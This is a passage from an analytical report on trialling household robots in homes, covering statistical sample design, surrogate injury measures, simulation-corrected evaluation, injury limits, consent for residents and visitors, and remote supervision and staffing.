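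Take ten tasks in each of 30 homes, a correlation of 0.2 and a success rate of 56%, the same rate that Figure reported from its 30 homes:

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 300 / 2.8 ≈ 107.

For an observed rate of 56%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / n). With n = 300, it would be just under six percentage points. With n = 107, it is more than nine points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 65%.

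| Design | Total tasks | Effective sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 homes, 10 tasks each | 300 | 107 | 9.4 points |
| 30 homes, 20 tasks each | 600 | 125 | 8.7 points |
| 60 homes, 5 tasks each | 300 | 167 | 7.5 points |
| 100 homes, 3 tasks each | 300 | 214 | 6.6 points |

Doubling the tasks in the same 30 homes adds little information. Even an unlimited number of tasks there would give only as much information as 150 independent tasks, which is less than five tasks in each of 60 homes would give. Extra homes cost more than extra tasks, since each needs a robot, an installation visit and a resident's consent.

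The correlation of 0.2 is a guess. At 0.05, the original 300 tasks would give as much information as 207 independent tasks, and at 0.5, only 55. The developer can roughly estimate the correlation from the first ten homes, then use a higher value to plan the next group, because ten homes are too few to measure it well.

### Learning from smaller events

Serious injuries are rare, so the developer can learn faster by counting more common events that tend to precede them, such as near misses or hard contacts. Researchers call this a surrogate measure. Bishop (2016), a safety engineer, proposed one for self-driving cars in a reply to the RAND study *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*. He suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and air bags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal. By that measure, 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough.

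Waymo's results in Atlanta show the advantage of also counting less severe, more common crashes. Waymo estimated that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over 5.4 million miles. Even having none of these crashes would prove little, since a typical driver would have a 30% chance of doing the same. But the 94% reduction in air-bag crashes and the 86% reduction in crashes with any injury were already statistically significant.

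The developer of the household robot could define a hard contact as one above half the force limit, and assume that one in 500 causes a serious injury. Suppose the trial records 15 hard contacts in 52,000 hours. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as 23 in that time, or about 440 per million hours. Dividing by 500 gives 0.9 serious injuries per million hours, so a trial of 100 homes appears to have shown an injury rate that would otherwise take 3 million hours to show.

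The weak point is the assumed ratio of one in 500. If the real ratio is one in 50, the bound rises to nine injuries per million hours, and nobody can measure the ratio accurately without observing injuries. Using a ratio from human data is also risky. Waymo's human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. Waymo's own cars had about 183 injury crashes, so at the human ratio ten would have been serious, but only about three were. The mix of crashes had also changed. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

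In that case the surrogate made the cars look more dangerous than they were. A surrogate could also make a robot look safer than it is. For example, an update that teaches the robot to keep its arms close to its body might halve the number of bumps but make it more likely to fall on the stairs, which would put residents in more danger despite the lower count.

Contact counts are therefore most useful when the conditions that determine whether a contact causes an injury stay the same. Bishop's argument depends on the seat belts still being there. For a robot, the corresponding conditions are its speed cap, its padding, the loads it carries and the people it lives with. A ratio of contacts to injuries measured while a robot carried towels around healthy adults does not apply when it works near a toddler or carries a pan of soup, so the developer needs a new ratio whenever the operating domain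 expands to include them.

Some hazards, such as the blanket left on a heater, produce no contact to count, so inspecting rooms after the robot has finished is more useful than reading its force sensors. Sinha and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the common-sense rules a general-purpose robot must follow, so nobody can list all the near misses either.

The developer also has to decide how minor an event to count. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the collisions Waymo reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. A total with many such events may reflect the sensitivity of the detectors more than the danger. If the robot's sensors automatically apply a fixed force threshold, the count is at least consistent from one home to the next.

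### Adding simulated tests to real ones

Simulations are much quicker to run than home visits, but they can be wrong in a consistent direction. For example, the video simulator in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* predicted success rates that were too low. A developer who knows the size of such an error can correct for it.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method for this called SureSim. Staff run a small number of scenes both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. They take the average simulated score and add the average difference (real minus simulated) from the paired scenes. For example, if a robot scores 50% across 2,000 simulated scenes, and scores eight points higher in reality than in simulation on the paired ones, the corrected estimate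 is 58%. The method also calculates a margin of error that remains valid with small samples, however poor the simulator is.

The researchers tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With one controller, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Using 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, SureSim narrowed the range of plausible scores from 18.7 points to 16. Real tests alone would have needed over 25% more objects to reach the same precision. With a second controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was a little over 20%. In an easier set of starting positions, where the correlation was close to zero, the simulations did not reduce the number of real tests needed.

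Running more simulations doesn't remove this limit. The researchers ran up to 50,000, but the benefit levelled off within about 5,000 because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 real tests. The developer should run a few dozen paired tests and check the correlation before paying for a large simulation.

The method is much less helpful for serious injuries. It corrects the simulator using real outcomes, and a good trial has no real injuries to compare with the simulated ones. A simulator that never shows the robot falling downstairs would agree perfectly with 60 real tests in which the robot didn't fall. Even if the 25% reduction applied, it would only cut 3 million hours to 2.25 million.

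### Comparing two versions of a robot

Often the developer has a narrower question, such as whether a new version of the model is better than the old one. The traditional approach is to fix the number of tests in advance, run them all and then analyse the results. Checking after every test and stopping as soon as the new version is ahead makes it more likely that a version that is no better will appear to win by chance.

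*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a method that lets developers check the results after every test without that problem. Before starting, the developer chooses the maximum number of tests and an acceptable risk of naming the wrong winner, usually 5%. STEP spreads that risk evenly over the planned tests. A program then works out, for every pair of scores possible after each test, whether the evidence is strong enough to stop. If the tests reach the maximum without a clear answer, the comparison ends with no winner.

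The size of the difference determines how many tests this takes:

| Comparison | Success rates | Tests of each needed for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late versions of one model | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, one model with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different models | 68% and 76% | No decision after 100 |
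| Putting a carrot on a plate, one model with more and less clutter | 59% and 68% | No decision after 100 |
| Stacking cubes in simulation, two different models | 0% and 3% | 225 |

The ranges reflect different choices for the maximum number of tests. Snyder and colleagues estimate that settling the two undecided comparisons with confidence would require a maximum of about 500 tests. In their simulations, STEP needed up to 32% fewer tests than earlier sequential methods. That saving is useful but small compared with the difference between 20 tests and 500. Fifty tests of each version are probably too few to support a developer's claim of an eight-point improvement.

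STEP also assumes that the tests are independent, but tests in the same home are not. The simplest solution is to count each home once. Staff pick one chore at random in each home and have both versions try it, in random order. Detecting a difference as large as the one in towel folding might then take about 20 homes, while detecting a difference of eight points could take several hundred.

A version of the robot that folds laundry faster because it moves its arms faster could also bruise more people, so the developer needs to compare hard contacts as well as chore performance. Deciding when injuries should halt a trial is a separate problem with its own rules.

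### Choosing an acceptable rate

The limit of one serious injury per million hours has been only an example so far. Somebody has to choose the real one, and the three obvious options are to base it on human carers, base it on household appliances, or set an absolute limit.

Comparing robots with people seems the most natural choice, but the result depends on which people. Waymo compares its cars with average drivers on similar roads in the same areas, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. This shows whether its cars improve on the present situation. Waymo's other research uses a stricter standard, a driver who is sober and watching the road, but nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers without knowing how many miles they drive, and that figure is unknown.

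To compare the robot with human carers, the developer would also need the number of injuries per hour of carers' work in similar homes, during the same chores. An overall rate for carers would make a towel-folding robot look safer than it is, because carers also do riskier work, such as lifting an 80-year-old out of the bath. Even a matched rate would not cover most of the 100 homes, where the robot replaces the residents' own work.

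Hospital records could show how many people were hurt by appliances, but not how many hours people used them. An injury rate for washing machines would also be a poor guide to the risk residents will accept from a robot because, unlike a washing machine, a robot can approach guests who didn't agree to interact with it.

An absolute limit avoids these problems, and everyone can see how much risk it allows. But even at a low injury rate, a large fleet will still hurt many people. At one serious injury per million hours, with 20 hours of use a week in each home, we would expect about one injury every ten years across 100 homes, ten a year across 10,000 homes, and more than 1,000 a year across a million. Whoever sets the limit should therefore consider the planned fleet size as well as the trial, and set a much lower limit for deaths.

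An absolute limit is better for injuries in classes 3 and 4, since the trial will have too few of them for any comparison. The staggered start allows a direct comparison for bruises and small cuts. The 70 homes that receive their robots in week 17 can record every minor injury during chores for the 16 weeks before, using the same diary as the homes that already have robots. That gives 1,120 home-weeks without a robot. The developer could then test whether the robot is at most slightly worse than the household itself.

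The developer should publish the limits before the first robot arrives, so that it cannot choose them to fit the results. If the limit is one event per million hours, a trial of 52,000 hours with no such events is almost 60 times too short to show that the robot meets it. The safety case therefore also has to rely on protections that don't depend on a long record, such as the walking-speed cap and the locked cupboard. During wider release, the developer should add homes in steps, starting each step only after collecting the required hours from the last.

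## Getting consent from household members, visitors and co-workers

When a developer publishes an injury limit, it states how much risk it considers acceptable, but the people who live and work near the robot still have to decide whether they agree. They also have to decide whether to accept its cameras, because a robot searching for a laundry basket films anyone in the room.

A resident can consent separately to the physical risk that the robot bruises her or falls on her, to being watched through its cameras or having the footage stored, and to the developer training a model on the recordings. The physical risk ends when the robot leaves the house, but a recording lasts until someone deletes it, and its effect on a model can outlast the recording. A man who can't bend down may gladly risk a few bruises to have his laundry picked up, but still not want strangers labelling pictures of him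 in his bathrobe. A form with only one signature line doesn't let him agree to the first and refuse the second.

### What valid consent requires

The most useful guidance comes from trials in which researchers assign whole groups, such as hospital wards or schools, to a treatment. Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012) make 15 recommendations for such trials in the *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials*. They hold that consent is valid only if the choice is informed, voluntary and considered. Researchers therefore have to explain the purpose, the procedures, the data they will collect, the benefits and risks, and the alternatives to taking part.

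The risks are the hardest part to explain honestly, because the developer doesn't know them yet. If nobody has been seriously hurt in the first three homes, the developer could tell the next seven households, "There have been no serious injuries so far, but we have not run the robot for long enough to know how likely one is."

US federal research-ethics rules mainly cover studies that the government funds, carries out or regulates, so a company that pays for its own trial of a towel-folding robot may fall outside them. But a trial in 100 homes that supports sales to thousands of others fits Weijer and colleagues' definition of research, a systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge, even if the company calls it product testing. The developer should still follow the rules and have an independent ethics committee approve its consent forms, since it has an interest in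 getting people to sign.

The EU AI Act's *Article 61* requires informed consent before companies test high-risk AI systems on people in real-world conditions. Companies must explain the test's purpose, the likely inconvenience, how long each person's part will last, and the right to refuse or withdraw without giving a reason. They must also explain how people can have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded, which for a robot would include how to cancel an instruction. Each person receives a copy of their dated consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* has since moved machinery to a separate route. Under the Act's *Art. 60a*, each member state decides whether to allow such tests, but any state that does must keep the consent requirement.

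The conditions in Article 60 of the EU AI Act protect "subjects", meaning people who participate in the testing. A plumber who walks past the robot hardly participates, so the duty to obtain consent may not extend to him. Data-protection law does cover him if he can be identified from a recording. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Because it must be specific, a company can't treat permission for a robot to fold towels as permission to train a model on the recordings. But the GDPR also lets companies use personal data on other grounds, including their own "legitimate interests", so filming the plumber might be lawful without his consent.

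People may also assume they have protections that do not exist. In *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study of attitudes to social robots in the home, one participant expected strict medical-privacy rules to apply. The main US health-privacy law generally does not cover what a household robot records unless an organisation bound by that law, such as a hospital, is involved. American households should therefore know before signing that footage of pill bottles on the counter may have no special protection.

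### Can the householder agree for everyone?

One signature per home would be much simpler for developers, and there is an argument for it:

1. A householder may decide what comes into the home.
2. Guests who object to the robot may leave.
3. Therefore, the householder's consent is enough.

Staying near the robot counts as agreeing to the trial only if people know about the robot, can leave without losing much, and can escape what they object to by leaving. Everyday practice gives some support to relying on this kind of agreement, since people keep large dogs, gas cookers and doorbell cameras without asking their guests to sign anything.

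The argument is strongest for a visiting plumber, because the householder can let the robot in and the plumber can leave. But he would lose his fee by leaving, and he may not know about the robot until it films him. Leaving at that point would protect him from a collision, but the footage would still exist.

The first premise is false for a tenant's flatmate. The tenant who signed up for the trial has no more authority over the shared kitchen than the flatmate does, and the flatmate can avoid the robot only by moving out.

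A live-in carer has even more to lose, because if she objects she could lose both her job and her home. The householder can't consent for her either, because she is able to decide for herself. Weijer and colleagues accept consent on someone else's behalf only from a person who knows their values well, and typically only when they can't make the decision themselves.

A toddler cannot leave or understand what he would be agreeing to. His parents can, but their authority to consent for him has limits. *What do international ethics guidelines say*, a comparison of guidelines for medical research, lists conditions for research on people who can't consent. A legal representative must authorise it in writing, researchers must respect any dissent, and they must be unable to get the same knowledge from people who can consent. If the research has no prospect of directly benefiting the person, the risk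 must be minimal. A toddler benefits little from a robot that folds towels, which is another reason to put homes with children on their own ladder. His dissent is easy to recognise, and if he cries or backs away, the robot should leave the room.

An employer may bring a robot into its warehouse, but an employee may fear for her job if she walks away from it. An engineer may have the same fear about saying no when her manager asks for volunteers for the staff-home stage. Weijer and colleagues call someone who speaks for a group, such as a school principal, a "gatekeeper". A gatekeeper can give permission for an organisation to join a trial, but this permission never replaces the consent of the people in the organisation. Weijer and colleagues also ask ethics committees to look closely at how researchers recruit people who are low in a hierarchy.

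*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) warns that domestic abusers could misuse robots in the home. A controlling partner could sign up for a trial, speak for the household and gain a camera that follows people from room to room. Outsiders can't always see this kind of pressure, so trial staff should interview each adult alone.

The householder's signature settles only whether the robot may enter. The developer has to ask every other adult who lives or works there.

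### Why not waive consent for visitors?

In many cluster-randomised trials, individuals cannot opt out. If a hospital ward adopts a new way of washing hands, its patients cannot choose to keep the old one. An ethics committee may then waive consent, but Weijer and colleagues would allow this only if the study is infeasible without a waiver and its risks are no greater than those of daily life. Largent, Joffe and colleagues (2024) note in *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* that the waiver also must not violate people's rights and welfare.

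A robot trial meets neither of the conditions that Weijer and colleagues set. Someone can ask a visiting plumber for consent when he arrives at the door. The developer also cannot show that the risk is minimal, because measuring it is the purpose of the trial. After the first 260 hours without a serious injury, the evidence would still be consistent with a risk as high as 1.2% during an hour's visit. The true risk may be far lower, but the developer would have to prove that.

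Experience with consent waivers also suggests being strict. Largent and colleagues cite reviews of pragmatic trials (tests of treatments in ordinary care) published between 2014 and 2019. Researchers waived consent in 8.8% of the trials, and such trials are becoming more common. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* reports that waivers without proper justification are increasingly common.

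The rules can also leave visitors unprotected. Under the definition that Weijer and colleagues use, people count as research participants if, for example, researchers obtain identifiable private information about them, but not merely because a study puts them in danger. According to *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies*, US rules similarly exclude people who are at risk from a study but are not being studied. So if software blurs the plumber's face, he may lose his protection as a participant, even though the robot could still fall on him. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* goes further and treats people whom sensors pick up by accident as outside the definition of a human subject.

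*Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* reports that US rules set no specific limits on the risks to bystanders and do not require their consent. It also reports that the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch finds this hard to reconcile with the equal moral standing of participants and bystanders. Her objection is persuasive, because a broken hip is just as bad for a guest as for the resident who joined the trial.

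Researchers who deliberately infect volunteers with a disease have to deal with the same problem, because a volunteer could pass it on. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* discusses two solutions: ask the people at risk, or reduce their risk to near zero by isolating the volunteers. Isolation is a burden for a volunteer but not for a robot, which can go to a closed room, sit down and cover its cameras when a visitor arrives. Suppose that each home in the invented trial has three visits a week:

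100 homes × 3 visits × 26 weeks = 7,800 visits.

The robot runs for 20 of the roughly 112 hours a week when people are awake, so about 1,400 of those visits would interrupt it. If each interruption lasts an hour, the trial loses less than 3% of its robot-hours. The trial also yields no data on how the robot behaves around guests, so the developer should later invite some who have agreed in advance.

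Self-driving car tests are a weak precedent for testing household robots without visitors' consent. California let companies test the cars on public roads without asking pedestrians, but a company could not have asked everyone who crosses a street, while a household knows about most of its visitors beforehand. Streets are also public, so governments can set terms for everyone who uses them, and people who dislike the terms can protest. *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022) gives the example of Pennsylvania, whose vehicle code grants delivery robots the same rights as pedestrians. Laws of this kind have angered pedestrians, and other authorities have restricted robots in public spaces. There is no comparable public process for a private living room, and nobody there can consent on a guest's behalf.

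### The Roomba leak

In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner photographed a woman on the toilet and a young child. iRobot sent the pictures to Scale AI, a company that hires contractors to label images for training. Workers in Venezuela then shared some of the pictures in private online groups, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022), which summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review.

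iRobot replied that the pictures came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements. For MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), reporters read the agreements that several testers had signed. In the main one, of about 1,300 words, testers allowed iRobot to use their images for "internal training, including machine learning and object detection". None of the agreements explicitly mentioned that other people would look at the pictures. iRobot's spokesperson said that separate terms covered tests in which people labelled images, but the company declined to share its agreements.

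Testers' understanding depended mostly on what they already knew. One tester, Igor, who works in IT for a bank, realised that people would tag the videos. Another assumed that iRobot would watch the videos only if something went wrong. Several Americans didn't know that their data might go abroad, because the main agreement mentioned foreign servers only in a passage for testers outside the US. A developer can check for such misunderstandings by asking each person, before they sign, to explain in their own words who will see the footage and where.

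The agreement also shifted responsibility to the testers. iRobot encouraged them to remove anything sensitive from the robot's path, including children, which is hard in a home where children live. Albert Fox Cahn, who heads an anti-surveillance group, objected that one person was consenting for everybody in the home. iRobot said it had notified the people in the 15 leaked images that reporters had obtained, but other testers told the magazine they had heard nothing.

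Better forms would not have prevented the leak. Igor thought iRobot had disclosed the data collection responsibly, but he objected to a contractor being able to export the data. The developer of the household robot should therefore let people label footage only on computers that block copying, and should name any outside company that will see the footage.

### What 1X offers

1X promises NEO's owners more control. According to Oitzman (2025), in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, an owner can mark "no go" zones, and the robot can blur the faces of people it interacts with. The owner also schedules the teleoperator's sessions, which is a form of approval because the owner chooses when a stranger may look into the home.

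Journalists question how much protection this gives. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, notes that a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset gets access to the robot's body and cameras, and that the owner still has a walking camera in the house. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reports similar privacy concerns. These concerns matter more when more chores need an operator, and Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (October 2026) still described NEO as working under an operator's control.

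A trial would need to go further than these measures. Each session needs the owner's approval but not her guests'. Blurring faces doesn't hide voices, tattoos or the mail on the kitchen table, and if the blurring happens on a server, the unblurred image has already left the house. A no-go zone keeps the robot out of the bathroom, but its camera can still record through the open door. The robot also learns from the operator's sessions, so an owner who only wants a chore done may be supplying training data too.

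Some participants in *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) found the robot intrusive even though researchers told families when it would take a picture, agreed with them where it could go, processed images locally where they could, and gave them privacy switches. Trial designers also have less privacy research to draw on than they should. Gong and colleagues found that earlier reviews had covered attacks on such robots much more thoroughly than privacy.

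### A protocol for the invented trial

| Person | Physical risk | Recording | Training | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult resident, including a flatmate or live-in carer | Signs for themselves | Signs separately | Optional | Risk or recording: the home does not join. Training: staff exclude all footage of that person |
| Child | Parents sign | Parents sign | Off unless the parents opt in | If the child shows distress, the robot leaves the room |
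| Visitor | None: the robot stays in a closed room, unless the visitor has agreed in advance | None, with the same exception | Never | The robot stays where it is |
| Employee | Signs, once the employer has given permission | Signs separately | Optional | The employee works elsewhere for the same pay |

Recording has to be a condition of joining the trial, because nobody could investigate a fall without footage. Agreeing to the use of recordings for training need not be a condition, so a household should face no penalty for refusing. Leaving children out of the training data would protect their privacy but might make the robot worse at recognising a toddler, so under the rules in the table, parents decide. A participant in *Is it always watching?* asked for this choice over a child's images. Everyone signs again before the attendant leaves or the robot starts a more dangerous chore. Some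 shared flats and homes with carers will drop out under these rules, and the developer should include them in its published count of households that did not take part.

Visitors need to know about the robot before they set out. The household can send a notice when it books a visit, such as from a plumber, and also post it by the door: "A test robot works in this home. It stays in a closed room while you are here. If you see it moving, say 'robot, pause' or press the yellow button. To ask whether it has recorded you, or to have the recording deleted, call this number." Someone should also read the notice aloud to any visitor who cannot see it.

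Anyone may pause the robot, including a child or a guest who has signed nothing, but only an adult participant may restart it. After a pause command, the robot puts down what it is carrying, moves to its safe position and covers its cameras. Its microphone has to stay on to pick up the command, so a chip inside the robot should recognise those words without storing or sending any sound. Young children will sometimes pause the robot for fun, but the lost minutes are acceptable.

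Bathrooms and bedrooms are off limits, and their doors stay shut while the robot works. The robot records nothing outside its 20 hours a week. A shutter over the lens is better than a setting in an app because everyone in the room can see that it is closed. Staff delete routine footage after each review and keep only the clips they need to investigate an event. *Designing Robots for Families* suggests letting families inspect what a robot has captured. Each person should see only the clips they appear in, because a controlling partner could otherwise use the footage to check on everyone else.

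Residents may withdraw at any time. The EU AI Act gives people in real-world tests this right without penalty and lets them request the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, though withdrawal does not affect activities already carried out. Removing the footage's effect on a trained model is much harder than deleting the file, because nobody can identify which changes to the model's parameters came from one family's footage. The dependable method is to return to a version of the model that predates the footage and retrain it without that data. Since one home supplies 1% of the trial's robot-hours, the developer might have to repeat a whole training run to remove 1% of the trial data. Faster "unlearning" methods exist, but it is hard to verify that they have worked.

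The developer should keep all footage out of training until eight weeks after a household finishes the trial, so that anyone who changes their mind before then can have everything deleted. The delay causes little disruption, because the developer already freezes the model during each stage and staff can recreate an urgent fault in the mock home. Before anyone signs, the developer should explain that after the eight weeks it can still delete the recordings but may be unable to remove what a model has learned from them.

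Injuries must stay in the trial's records when a household withdraws. Otherwise, the developer would benefit from persuading an injured family to leave. Staff keep the severity class, the cause and the robot-hours, and remove anything that identifies the household.

At a workplace, the developer should consult the workers as a group while the plan can still change. Weijer and colleagues recommend consulting the group about a trial's design, conduct and reporting, but they do not make its recommendations binding. The developer should at least answer each recommendation in writing, and should include agency staff and night cleaners, who often work for a different company. Somebody other than a manager then asks each employee for consent in private. The conversation has to cover risks to the employee's career, because footage of a packing line, for example, can show who packs slowly. The developer's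 contract with the employer should forbid the employer to use the footage to assess or discipline anyone. Managers receive only a rota, which also assigns some willing employees to the area without robots so that it doesn't reveal who refused. If the site has no such area, the robot works behind a barrier during the shifts of anyone who refused.

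## Supervising robots on site and from a distance

Anyone in the home may pause the robot, but somebody first has to notice a problem. In the invented trial, an attendant in the room watches for problems in stage 3, and a remote supervisor does so in stage 4. Supervision can take four forms, which catch different failures at very different speeds.

| Form of supervision | Failures the person can catch | Time needed |
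|---|---|---|
| Attendant in the room | Anything they can see, hear or smell, including a child coming up behind the robot | About a second |
| Full teleoperation | Bad grips and wrong objects, if the cameras show them | A person's reaction time plus the network delay |
| Remote approval or advice | Dangerous plans, before the robot carries them out | Seconds to minutes |
| Alarm that calls for help | Only problems that the robot's sensors or software detect | Seconds to minutes, and longer if other robots are waiting |

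Only an on-site attendant can lift a fallen robot off someone or mop up water it has spilled. A teleoperator has to rely on the robot's cameras, which also let them see into the home.

Having a person approve a robot's plan is slow but useful. In a small pilot described in *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation*, people approved a list of steps before any robot moved, and the first action came an average of 198 seconds after the request. A supervisor can use this check to reject a plan that uses bleach and ammonia on the same sink, but it is too slow to help when a glass slips. Alarms can fail too, because the model won't raise one if it doesn't classify handing a toddler a knife as dangerous.

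### What a second of delay costs

Suppose that a resident steps in front of the robot while it is walking at 1.4 metres a second. The video takes 0.15 seconds to reach the remote supervisor, who needs 0.7 seconds to react and press stop. The command takes another 0.15 seconds to get back. In that time the robot travels:

1.4 m/s × 1 s = 1.4 m,

and it has not yet started to brake.

The network delay in this example is realistic. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 0.15 seconds for its support staff in the US and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. In 2026 US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven self-driving companies for their figures. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, gives average one-way delays of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, and the longest worst-case delay was 0.5 seconds. With a delay of half a second in each direction, the robot would travel 2.4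 metres before it received the command.

If a remote stop command takes one second to arrive, a robot capped at 0.3 metres a second moves 30 centimetres before receiving it. But a resident can still walk into the robot in that time, and a toppling robot hits the floor at about the time the command arrives. A remote supervisor therefore can't be relied on to prevent collisions and falls, so the speed cap, contact sensors and automatic stop have to work on the robot itself.

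If the supervisor's signal disappears for half a second, the robot should go to its safe position without waiting for instructions. California asks companies that test driverless cars to describe what the car will do if it loses its connection, and a robot's safety case should do the same.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The example assumed that the supervisor was looking at the right screen. People find it hard to keep watching when almost nothing happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch for brief, occasional signals, such as a double step by the hand of a clock, and they reliably missed more signals after the first half hour. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the research that followed. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites an experiment in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes,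 and *Underload on the Road* reports that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes.

Results from driving simulators are less consistent. *Mind the road* found no overall effect of time on how fast people responded to hazards. Their responses slowed slightly over time when the car partly drove itself, but stayed about the same when they drove manually.

Robot supervisors would probably perform worse than the laboratory figures suggest. Three of the classic experiments that Klein and Feltmate describe had about 30 signals an hour. If a robot needs a safety intervention once in 50 hours, interventions are 1,500 times rarer than those signals, and someone watching the robot full time would see less than one a week. In another experiment in the review, people detected a smaller share of the signals when signals were rarer. So as a robot improves and needs fewer interventions, its supervisor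 is likely to miss a larger share of them.

Telling people to concentrate had no effect in Mackworth's experiments. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. In a later experiment, a 30-second break every five minutes also helped a great deal.

The developer can give supervisors feedback on the job by playing recordings of near misses in their video feed and immediately telling them whether they reacted in time. The real robot has to stand still during each recording, because nobody is watching it. The recordings also measure how well supervisors perform. A supervisor who misses six out of 60 would presumably miss at least one in ten real emergencies.

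### How many robots one person can watch

A supervisor who watches more robots sees emergencies more often but has less attention for each robot. Someone who looks at ten video feeds for three seconds each returns to each robot only every 30 seconds, and a fall takes little more than one second. People also differ in where they look. *Attune* (2026) describes a tool that records supervisors' eye movements and then asks them what drew their attention, and its user study found varied patterns. The developer should therefore test each supervisor on the actual screens before deciding how many robots that person will watch.

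Assigning one robot to each supervisor is a sensible start for continuous watching, but it is expensive. If supervisors alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of other work, each full-time supervisor watches for 20 hours a week, so covering the full fleet's 2,000 weekly hours takes 100 supervisors. If each supervisor watches two robots at once, it takes 50.

One person can support many more robots by answering their requests than by watching them. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. These staff do not monitor the cars continuously, so the ratio does not justify assigning that many robots to a supervisor who must spot their mistakes.

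*Teleoperation system for multiple robots with intuitive hand recognition interface* shows how much an operator's workload depends on whether the robots can navigate by themselves. One operator in charge of three mobile robots was busy for 21 of 221 seconds when the robots navigated by themselves, and for 435 of 465 seconds when the operator steered them. By simple division, at seven seconds per robot, one person could handle about 30 self-navigating robots, but only if no two needed help at once.

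In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang et al., 2026), two people supervised twelve robots. One walked among the robots, reset the objects and called for takeovers, which the other carried out by remote control. This arrangement suits a laboratory or perhaps a warehouse, but it wouldn't work for twelve robots in twelve homes because nobody could walk from one to the next.

### Robots that ask for help

Sinha and colleagues suggest that robots could ask questions when they are uncertain. The developer then has to decide how much uncertainty should trigger a question.

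A statistical method called conformal prediction sets this threshold from examples with known answers. Staff set up 99 scenes in the mock home, such as a request to put "the bottle" away when there are several on the counter. In each scene the model scores every possible action, and staff record the score of the correct one. They rank the recorded scores from highest to lowest and use the 95th as the threshold. In a new scene of the same kind, the correct action has at least a 95% chance of reaching the threshold. The robot carries out an action if it is the only one to reach the threshold, and otherwise asks for help.

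Using the lowest of the 99 scores instead would raise the chance to 99%. But more wrong actions would also reach the threshold, so the robot would ask more often.

The 95% is an average that applies only to scenes like those in the tests. An unfamiliar kitchen with an unlabelled spray bottle may not resemble them, and a model can give a dangerous action a high score. The robot should need approval for any action that could cause a class 3 or 4 injury, whatever the score.

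Zhai and colleagues instead train a model to predict at each step whether a person needs to take over, and they keep updating it with new data from the robots and operators. Such a model could still miss kinds of failure that the operators never noticed.

Frequent requests for help can overwhelm the people who answer them. Suppose that all 100 robots are working one evening, that each asks for help twice an hour and that an answer takes a minute on average. That is 200 minutes of work an hour, which four people can just about manage. If requests arrive at random, the average wait is about a minute with four people and about three seconds with six.

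Now suppose that a problem such as a faulty update affects every robot at once, and requests triple to 600 an hour. Six people can answer only 360 an hour. If each robot could have more than one request waiting, the queue would reach 120 requests after half an hour, and a new request would take 20 minutes to reach the front.

Something similar happened to Waymo on December 20, 2025, when a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation from a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. More than 1,500 cars stalled, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one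 ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

Waymo introduced its confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. A robot developer should therefore recalculate staffing before each new group of homes joins, and test the staffing level with a simulated surge in requests. A robot should also ask its question before it picks up a pan of soup, because it may have to wait for an answer.

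Remote staff may also give a wrong answer. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked remote staff whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, says that an employee answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, though there was no crash. All seven companies later assured the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car had followed it. A robot's safety gates should check instructions from remote staff as strictly as plans from the model.

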